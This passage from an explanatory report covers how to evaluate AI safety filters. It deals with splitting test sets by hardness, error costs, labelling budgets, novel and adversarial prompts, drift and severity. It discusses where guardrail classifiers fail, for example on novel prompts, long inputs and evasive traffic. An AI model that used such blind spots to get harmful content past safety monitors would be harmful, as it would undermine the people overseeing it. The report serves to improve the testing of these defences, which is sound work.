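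Which filter is better on the hard stratum depends on what each kind of error costs. For one stratum, the expected cost per text is

cost = π × FNR × c_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × c_alarm

where π is the share of harmful texts in the stratum, FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, and the two values of c are the costs of one missed harmful text and one false alarm. On the 400 test texts, filter B avoids 78 false alarms in exchange for 14 more misses. Filter A is therefore cheaper if one miss costs more than about 5.6 false alarms.

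Harmful texts are usually rarer in traffic than in test sets. If only 5% of the hard requests are harmful, then among 1,000 hard requests filter A will miss 2 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 253 harmless ones, while filter B will miss 9 and wrongly flag about 6. Filter A is now better only if a miss does more harm than about 35 false alarms. That may well be true for requests about biological weapons, but it is hard to defend for mild insults. An operator can compare the filters overall by adding up the harm from errors in each stratum, weighted by that stratum's share of traffic.

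False positives and false negatives also harm different people. Wei and colleagues treat a false positive as an interference with somebody's freedom of expression and a false negative as a failure to protect people from discrimination. The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens after the block. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones and can get in the way of harmless users. It lets those users retry a prompt on a less capable model, which reduces the harm from each false alarm.

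### Spending a labelling budget

Labelling is often the largest expense, and if testers label a random sample of traffic, most of that money goes to easy texts. If 2% of traffic is hard, a random sample of 1,000 texts would include only about 20 hard ones. In stratified sampling, the tester instead chooses how many texts to label in each stratum.

The strata must exist before the labels do, so kDN, which needs a text's own label, can't define them. The tester could use the disagreement among a text's neighbours or the score from some classifier. For simplicity, assume that these strata have the same error rates for filter A as before, 1% and 21%. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate of the overall error is

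n_h = n × W_h × s_h ÷ Σ_j (W_j × s_j), with s_h = √(e_h × (1 − e_h))

Here n is the budget and n_h the number of labels for stratum h. The value s_h measures how much the results vary within the stratum, and it is highest when the filter is wrong half the time. The table compares three ways of spending 1,000 labels, using the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

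| Allocation | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, hard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | 980 | 20 | 0.37 points | 9.1 points |
| Best for the overall rate | 923 | 77 | 0.33 points | 4.6 points |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.44 points | 1.8 points |

An equal split gives a much better estimate for hard texts and a slightly worse one for traffic as a whole, which is probably a good trade for a report by hardness.

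The evaluator then needs to weight each stratum's error rate by its share of traffic. With the equal split, filter A would make about 5 errors on the easy texts and 105 on the hard ones, a raw error rate of 11%. The weighted estimate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 21% = 1.4%, so the raw figure would overstate filter A's error rate in use by a factor of almost eight.

Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on the comments their keyword filter let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. They sorted the comments into eight groups by a classifier's score, labelled 50 from each, and used the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the groups. They added one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to each group's sample before estimating the group's variation. Without these, a group with no toxic comments in its first 50 would appear to have no variation and would get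 no more labels.

The researchers needed about 940 labels to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, compared with 2,247 for random sampling. Even with a simple classifier based on single words, they needed only about 1,240. A poor sorting classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels. When the researchers looked for personal attacks on six Reddit forums, the method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling, although they had trained the sorting classifier on a different forum.

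*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) recommends a more cautious allocation, in which each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, because nobody knows before labelling how much the results vary. Within each stratum, the method samples items that are probably misclassified more often and then gives them less weight. On images of handwritten digits with an error rate of 1%, its mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that of random sampling. On two other data sets, the same weighting without strata did better.

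*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) also recommends proportional allocation and advises caution with adaptive schemes when the test data may differ from the training data. This advice is sensible for estimating an overall rate, but proportional allocation would again leave only 20 labels for the hard stratum. A tester who wants to report on that stratum has to allocate more labels to it.

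### When a filter's past errors define the hard set

If a developer skips the reference set and calls a text hard because the current filter got it wrong, the next version will look better than it is, even if nothing has improved.

Suppose that a filter always fails on 50 of 1,000 texts. On the other 950, its success depends partly on chance details of training, and it fails on each with a probability of about 5.3%, which adds another 50 failures on average. The developer collects the 100 failures as a hard set and retrains the filter, changing nothing except the random starting point. The expected results are:

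| | Errors, first version | Errors, retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 "hard" texts | 100 | 53 |
| The other 900 texts | 0 | 47 |
| All 1,000 texts | 100 | 100 |

The error rate on the hard set appears to have fallen by almost half because of regression to the mean. When a group is chosen for its extreme results, some of those results were due to bad luck, which doesn't repeat. A report on the hard set alone would omit the 47 new errors, which are on texts that the developer has no reason to look at.

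However, half of the original failures were systematic, and these recur. Phang and colleagues examined items that people had written to mislead one language model, RoBERTa-Large. A separately trained copy of RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than chance on them, while most other models performed at about chance. A hard set built from one model's failures therefore mixes that model's real weaknesses with bad luck, and the first result alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

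The developer can correct for this by also retraining the old version from a new starting point and comparing the two retrained filters on the hard set. If both make about 53 errors, the new version is no better on that set. OpenAI uses a similar comparison in its forecasts. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write new final replies to past conversations, then compared the two simulations, so any distortion from the method should affect both models. Taking hardness from a separate reference set avoids the problem.

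### What an operator would do differently

For an operator with 2% hard traffic, the report would break the tie in favour of filter A and show where to look for improvements. Although 84 of filter A's 100 test errors were on hard texts, easy texts are so common in traffic that they account for 0.98 of its 1.4 percentage points of error there, or 70%.

If the operator sent every hard request to human reviewers and they decided all of them correctly, filter A's error would drop only from 1.4% to about 1%, and filter B's only from 5% to 4.9%. With a million requests a day, they would have 20,000 to review. The annotator in the study by Wei and colleagues labelled about 600 comments an hour, and at that rate the review would take about 33 hours of work a day. But most personal attacks are easy to recognise, and hard requests would take longer. Wei and colleagues note that some borderline content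 may need a legal expert or even a court's decision. Review is easier to justify if the hard requests include dangerous ones, where a single miss could do serious harm.

Changing the threshold mostly helps with texts that score close to it. Filter A wrongly flags more than a quarter of the hard harmless texts, so a higher threshold might remove many of these false alarms but cause more misses. The operator can rerun the table at several thresholds and choose the one with the lowest expected loss. If filter B gives high harm scores to bread recipes, no reasonable threshold will fix the problem.

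The two filters also need different training data. Filter A's developer should collect more borderline examples, especially harmless texts that resemble harmful requests. Filter B does as badly on easy texts as on hard ones, so its developer should read the 80 easy errors and look for a shared cause, such as a particular word or format. Developers should be careful about removing hard texts. Valeriano and colleagues warn that removing hard cases from medical data can be risky even if it improves a model's performance, and they prefer to let specialists decide whether to keep, correct or remove them.

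### The case against

A report with four strata and two kinds of error is harder to read than a single error rate, because it has eight rates per filter, each with an interval, and some will differ between filters by chance. OpenAI, for example, tested the differences between two models across several kinds of content at a 10% significance level, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that level, eight independent comparisons of two equally good filters would have a 57% chance of producing at least one apparently significant difference. A tester can correct for this by dividing the significance level by eight, but then only large differences will count as significant.

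Small strata make this worse. A tester needs roughly 1,050 hard harmful texts for each filter to distinguish a false negative rate of 5% from one of 8% fairly reliably, or somewhat fewer if both filters classify the same texts and tend to make the same errors. Few test sets have that many. With the 100 in the example, only a difference as large as 4% versus 18% is clear.

Cut-points give evaluators another way to flatter a filter. Here are invented results for two more filters, C and D, on the texts with the highest kDN:

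| kDN | Texts | Errors, filter C | Errors, filter D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.8 or 1 | 100 | 38 | 30 |

Filter C has the lower error rate on hard cases (17.5% against 19.5%) if "hard" means a kDN of at least 0.4, but filter D does (24% against 29%) if it means at least 0.6. Each developer could defend the cut-point that suits its own filter. Fixing the cut-points in advance prevents this if someone else can confirm when they were fixed. Publishing the counts for every kDN value is a better safeguard, because readers can then try other cut-points.

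A more basic objection is that the average may already rank filters correctly. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated 12 language models attempting the same eight tasks of varying difficulty, and the plain average put them in exactly the right order. The average misordered systems that attempted different tasks. In a simulated comparison of security products, where some had faced mostly easy attacks, its rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.81. An operator who runs every filter on every text might therefore conclude that strata are unnecessary.

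But Kang's simulation assumes that a better system is more likely to succeed on every item, which rules out the reversal between filters A and B. The seven filters in the GLiGuard comparison ranked in nearly opposite order on two prompt sets, which suggests that reversals do happen with real filters, although those sets differed in more than difficulty.

A cheaper version would skip kDN and ask the test's writers to mark the hard texts. For a set of science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for 22 language models. If the same is true of safety texts, this shortcut could put many of the filters' errors in the wrong stratum.

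## Which serious failures would a report by hardness miss?

Neither a test writer's marks nor kDN can warn about a kind of text that nobody thought to collect. kDN always finds k nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Suppose that a filter lets a harmful text through. The table shows what kDN reports, with k = 5, for different places where the text could lie (the distances are invented):

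| Region | Distance to the neighbours | Neighbours' labels | kDN | How the miss would look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and mixed | 0.10 to 0.20 | 3 harmless, 2 harmful | 0.6 | Border error |
| Dense and uniform | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 harmful | 0 | Error on an easy case |
| Empty, closest to harmful texts | 0.70 to 0.75 | 5 harmful | 0 | Error on an easy case |
| Empty, closest to harmless texts | 0.70 to 0.75 | 5 harmless | 1 | Outlier or wrong label |

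kDN describes the text's surroundings correctly in the dense regions, but in the empty ones it depends on which labelled texts happen to be nearest, even if they are far away, and it gives the tester almost no information about the text.

The filter's own score doesn't help detect these failures either. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that a trained classifier has high confidence everywhere except near its own decision border. A text unlike anything in the training data will therefore usually be classified with high confidence, whether or not the classification is correct. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls confident errors "unknown unknowns" and gives the example of training pictures in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. A classifier trained on them might label a white dog as a cat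 with high confidence.

Safety data has many such gaps. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing data sets each cover only parts of the range of harms. The paper's own benchmark of 32,460 texts in 15 categories narrows the gaps but can't include harms that nobody has seen yet.

### Public and novel prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 novel. It gives separate accuracies on the two groups for nine of the filters, and all nine did worse on the novel prompts.

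The drop is hard to interpret, because 62% of the public prompts were harmful and 93% of the novel ones. A filter that rarely flags anything will lose accuracy on the novel group even if it treats harmful prompts the same way in both. But we can work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts each filter labelled correctly. Only ten novel prompts were harmless, so they can account for at most ten of a filter's correct answers, and Young's overall results then give the public share. The last two columns show these estimates:

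| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, novel | Harmful prompts labelled correctly, public | Harmful prompts labelled correctly, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
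| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B comes almost entirely from the mixture. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite filter, the three best filters on the public prompts, are real. WildGuard and the Granite filter caught about half as large a share of the novel harmful prompts as of the public ones. The novel accuracies have a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain these drops.

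The smaller Granite filter had the smallest gap between the two groups of prompts, but it got about half of the harmful prompts wrong in each. Young praises this filter for its small gap and argues that evaluators should rank filters mainly by how well they generalise, but a small gap by itself is a weak reason to recommend a filter. Young also suspects that some filters had overfitted to the public prompts or even trained on them, though the results can't prove it.

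Nobody calculated kDN for these prompts. If a tester had taken both the test set and the reference set from the public collections, Qwen3Guard would have scored well overall. Grouping its errors by hardness would have given the tester little reason to expect it to miss about two thirds of the novel harmful prompts.

### Distance as a second axis

A tester can at least find out which texts lie in empty regions. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this for live traffic. For each conversation, the system averages the distances to the ten nearest texts in the filter's training data:

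novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) ÷ 10

Each distance d is one minus the cosine similarity. To set a cut-off, the system calculates the same score for every training text, excluding that text from the comparison, and takes the 99th percentile. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its cut-off in nearly the same way but uses only the distance to the k-th neighbour. A tester could apply the method to the reference set and put every text above the cut-off into a separate "not covered" group, with its own error rates and no hardness value.

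Such a cut-off is set so that about 1% of ordinary texts exceed it. With a million requests a day, that would be 10,000 false alerts, so Sangfor's staff review only clusters of at least 30 similar conversations.

Ming and colleagues tested filters on three harmful subjects from real traffic that the filters had never been trained on and that look like ordinary text. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 55.4 out of 100 on misinformation that could cause physical harm and 63.2 on help with gambling, compared with 88.5 on Aegis, a public test set. It scored only 21.2 on false claims about territorial sovereignty, but many operators outside China wouldn't count such claims as harmful, so this score may reflect a difference in policy more than a failure to detect harm.

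Whether distance reveals these cases depends on what the distance measures. The novelty detector in another system, AdaptiveGuard, never flagged two of the three subjects because it measured nothing unusual in the texts. Ming and colleagues use an embedding intended to reflect meaning, but they say that in practice they learn of such gaps mainly from customers.

The best evidence that distance from the training data predicts errors comes from research on computer code. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, trained classifiers to distinguish functions with a security flaw from repaired versions of the same functions. Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points, towards chance, as the test functions got farther from the training data. But distance did not correctly rank the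 kinds of unfamiliar code by loss of accuracy. Functions with recently disclosed flaws were farthest away, yet accuracy fell most on functions from unfamiliar software projects.

The study also supports looking at neighbours' labels. When the researchers ranked repaired functions by how close they were to flawed ones in the training data, the false positive rate rose from 9.4% in the farthest tenth to 58.8% in the closest. A function in the closest tenth would probably have a high kDN. Distance and kDN therefore seem to pick up different errors, and a report could use both.

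Ievtushenko and colleagues measured distance to the classifier's own training data, which an outside tester rarely has. A text's distance to the tester's reference set shows whether kDN can be trusted for that text, but even if the text is far from that set, the classifier may have trained on thousands of similar texts and handle it well. The hardness of texts in a "not covered" group is therefore unknown, and the tester still has to count the errors on them.

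### Text from newer language models

New kinds of text also appear when people start using new tools. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, tested eight hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, written by six language models. Two people labelled each text, and a third joined in when they disagreed. The table gives the F1 scores of four detectors, averaged over the hateful and the harmless class:

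| Detector | Text from GPT-3.5 | Text from GPT-4 | Text by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Perspective and Moderation scored about 25 points lower on texts from one OpenAI model than on texts from its predecessor, while TweetHate's score hardly changed. Shen and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's texts lay farther from human writing on a map of embeddings than the other models' texts did, and suggest this could explain the poor results. But seven of the eight detectors did even worse on the human texts, so distance from human writing can't be the whole explanation.

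Their other explanation is more convincing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts dropped from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4. A report by hardness might have revealed some of these errors. If the reference set contained ordinary online comments, friendly texts full of swearing would probably have many hateful neighbours and therefore a high kDN.

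### Harmful sentences in long inputs

A text can also be easy by itself and hard in its surroundings. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three general language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find harmful sentences. When the models saw one sentence at a time, they caught most of the harmful ones:

| Type of harm | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
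|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 71% | 90% |
| Offensive language | 89% | 77% | 84% |
| Toxic comments | 98% | 94% | 97% |

The researchers then mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens (words and word fragments) and asked the models to give the list numbers of the harmful ones. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences when the researchers added harmless ones and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. The models usually did best when the harmful sentences were near the beginning.

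Part of the loss may come from Llama 3 flagging sentences less readily in lists. When given single sentences, it flagged 37% of the comments in a collection where only 11% were toxic, so it caught nearly all the toxic ones but raised many false alarms. In the lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share. The lists were also random collections of sentences, and picking out sentences by number is a different task from giving one verdict on a document. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about safety filters, but it is a good reason to test them on long inputs.

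kDN would be of little help here. If a tester calculates it for each sentence, a blunt insult looks easy wherever it appears. If the tester embeds the whole document, the harmless sentences will dominate the embedding, as in a long conversation. It would be better to report errors by input length and by the position of the harmful part.

### Checking a whole region at once

Any sample leaves gaps between its items, so some researchers have tried to prove that a filter is right throughout a region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for the last step of three toxicity classifiers they had trained. Before that step, the classifier turns the text into a list of numbers x. The last step multiplies each number by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b to get z, and converts z into a score, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

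The researchers took the lists for 10,000 texts known to be harmful and drew the smallest box that contains them, after rotating the axes so that the box fits tightly. If coordinate i runs from l_i to u_i inside the box, the lowest possible z is

z_min = Σ_i min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i) + b

The score always rises with z, so if it exceeds the threshold at z_min, the classifier provably flags every point in the box. For example, an invented box might have two coordinates, running from 0.2 to 1 and from −1 to 0.6, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0.5. The lowest z is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the whole box is certified. If one more harmful text extends the first coordinate's range down to −0.3, the lowest z becomes −0.7, the score drops to 0.33, and the box is no longer certified.

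No box passed for any of the three classifiers, even when Kezins and colleagues drew smaller boxes around clusters of texts. They present this as proof of safety holes, but for the single box around all the known harmful texts, the proof adds little to a plain list of misses. That box has to fail as soon as the classifier misses one of the texts, and some of them had scores between 0.002 and 0.070. It's also unclear whether a real text could ever land on a failing point, because no one can translate the point back into words.

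The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful texts and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The results differ from the share of 100 harmful test texts that each classifier caught at the same threshold:

| Classifier | Harmful test texts caught | Fitted distribution above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% |
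| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |

The first column estimates how often the classifier catches texts like those in the sample. The second describes a mathematical shape, and it is informative about harmful texts only to the extent that they follow that shape. The box test doesn't measure how often failures occur, since one failing point affects the result as much as a million would.

Region-based checks would be most useful for a narrow, well-understood kind of harm where an operator can't accept any misses. They don't solve the problem of empty regions, because, as Kezins and colleagues acknowledge, harms missing from the original texts get no region and so no certificate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back to test it.

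### When the strata get old

People who want to get harmful content past a filter stop sending what it blocks and repeat what it lets through, so the harmful texts in traffic shift towards those the filter handles badly. A kind of text that was rare when the tester built the reference set may be common a year later, and its neighbours in that set may be a poor guide to how hard it is now. The pattern changes again when the developer retrains the filter.

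Language also changes without anyone trying to avoid a filter. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult in Britain. *HALTT* (2026) cites several studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on texts written long before or after their training data. *ParsHate* (2026) found that a model trained on Persian posts from 2020 to early 2023 performed poorly on earlier ones.

A simple remedy is to split the test set by date. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 language models, using Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603, but most of that drop seems to come from a fall in the share of hateful posts. One small model apparently called every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share fell from about 50% to 29%, which alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64. Here too, the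 two error rates are a better guide than F1. GPT-4o's false negative rate works out at about 19% in both years, while its false positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained a recently coined word in place of an older word with the same meaning, so both should have received the same verdict. Six of the 20 models gave different verdicts on more than 10% of the pairs.

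Splitting by date takes little work if the texts have dates, and it is probably the easiest of these additions to adopt. The tester should at first leave the newest texts out of the reference set, to see how well the filter and the strata work on material that was not used to build either. Updating the reference set later will change the strata, as a new embedding does, so the tester will also need the old version for comparisons with earlier reports.

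### Severity

Even a perfect hardness value would not measure how much harm an error does. If a filter misses one of 1,000 easy harmful texts, its false negative rate in that stratum is 0.1%, which looks excellent even if the missed text is a plain request for help with a biological weapon. Twenty missed insults near the border would do far less harm but look much worse in the report.

The filter's score doesn't measure severity either. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for four levels of harm in each of 11 topics. For invasions of privacy, the levels run from general discussion to instructions that somebody could act on immediately. Experts labelled 988 test responses by these rules. The probability that filters assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly related to the level, so an operator can't find the most dangerous texts by sorting on the score.

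Yin and colleagues report that filters tend to miss milder responses more often than severe ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) similarly found that filters under attack were more robust on the more severe categories of harm. These averages are reassuring, but they can hide a few severe misses.

Severity needs a label separate from difficulty. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test set of images and texts, separates them by giving the same severity to all versions of a request with the same intent, however well each version hides that intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades harmful replies on a four-level scale that combines severity with the likelihood of real harm. Both use a language model to grade, so people should check at least the items in the highest level.

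A tester could then weight the errors by severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical test, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. By these weights, a filter that misses four severe easy texts and six mild hard ones scores 102, while one that misses 30 mild hard texts scores 30, despite making three times as many errors. But the test's developers chose the weights because they gave stable rankings, not because a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Publishing the number of misses at each severity level is safer, because operators can apply their own weights.

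Severe texts also need a large sample of their own. Even if a filter catches all of them, the tester needs about 380 to bring the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate down to 1%. Dividing those texts by hardness, distance and date would leave most groups too small to be useful, so for severe harms it is better to report one overall miss rate and have a person read every missed text.
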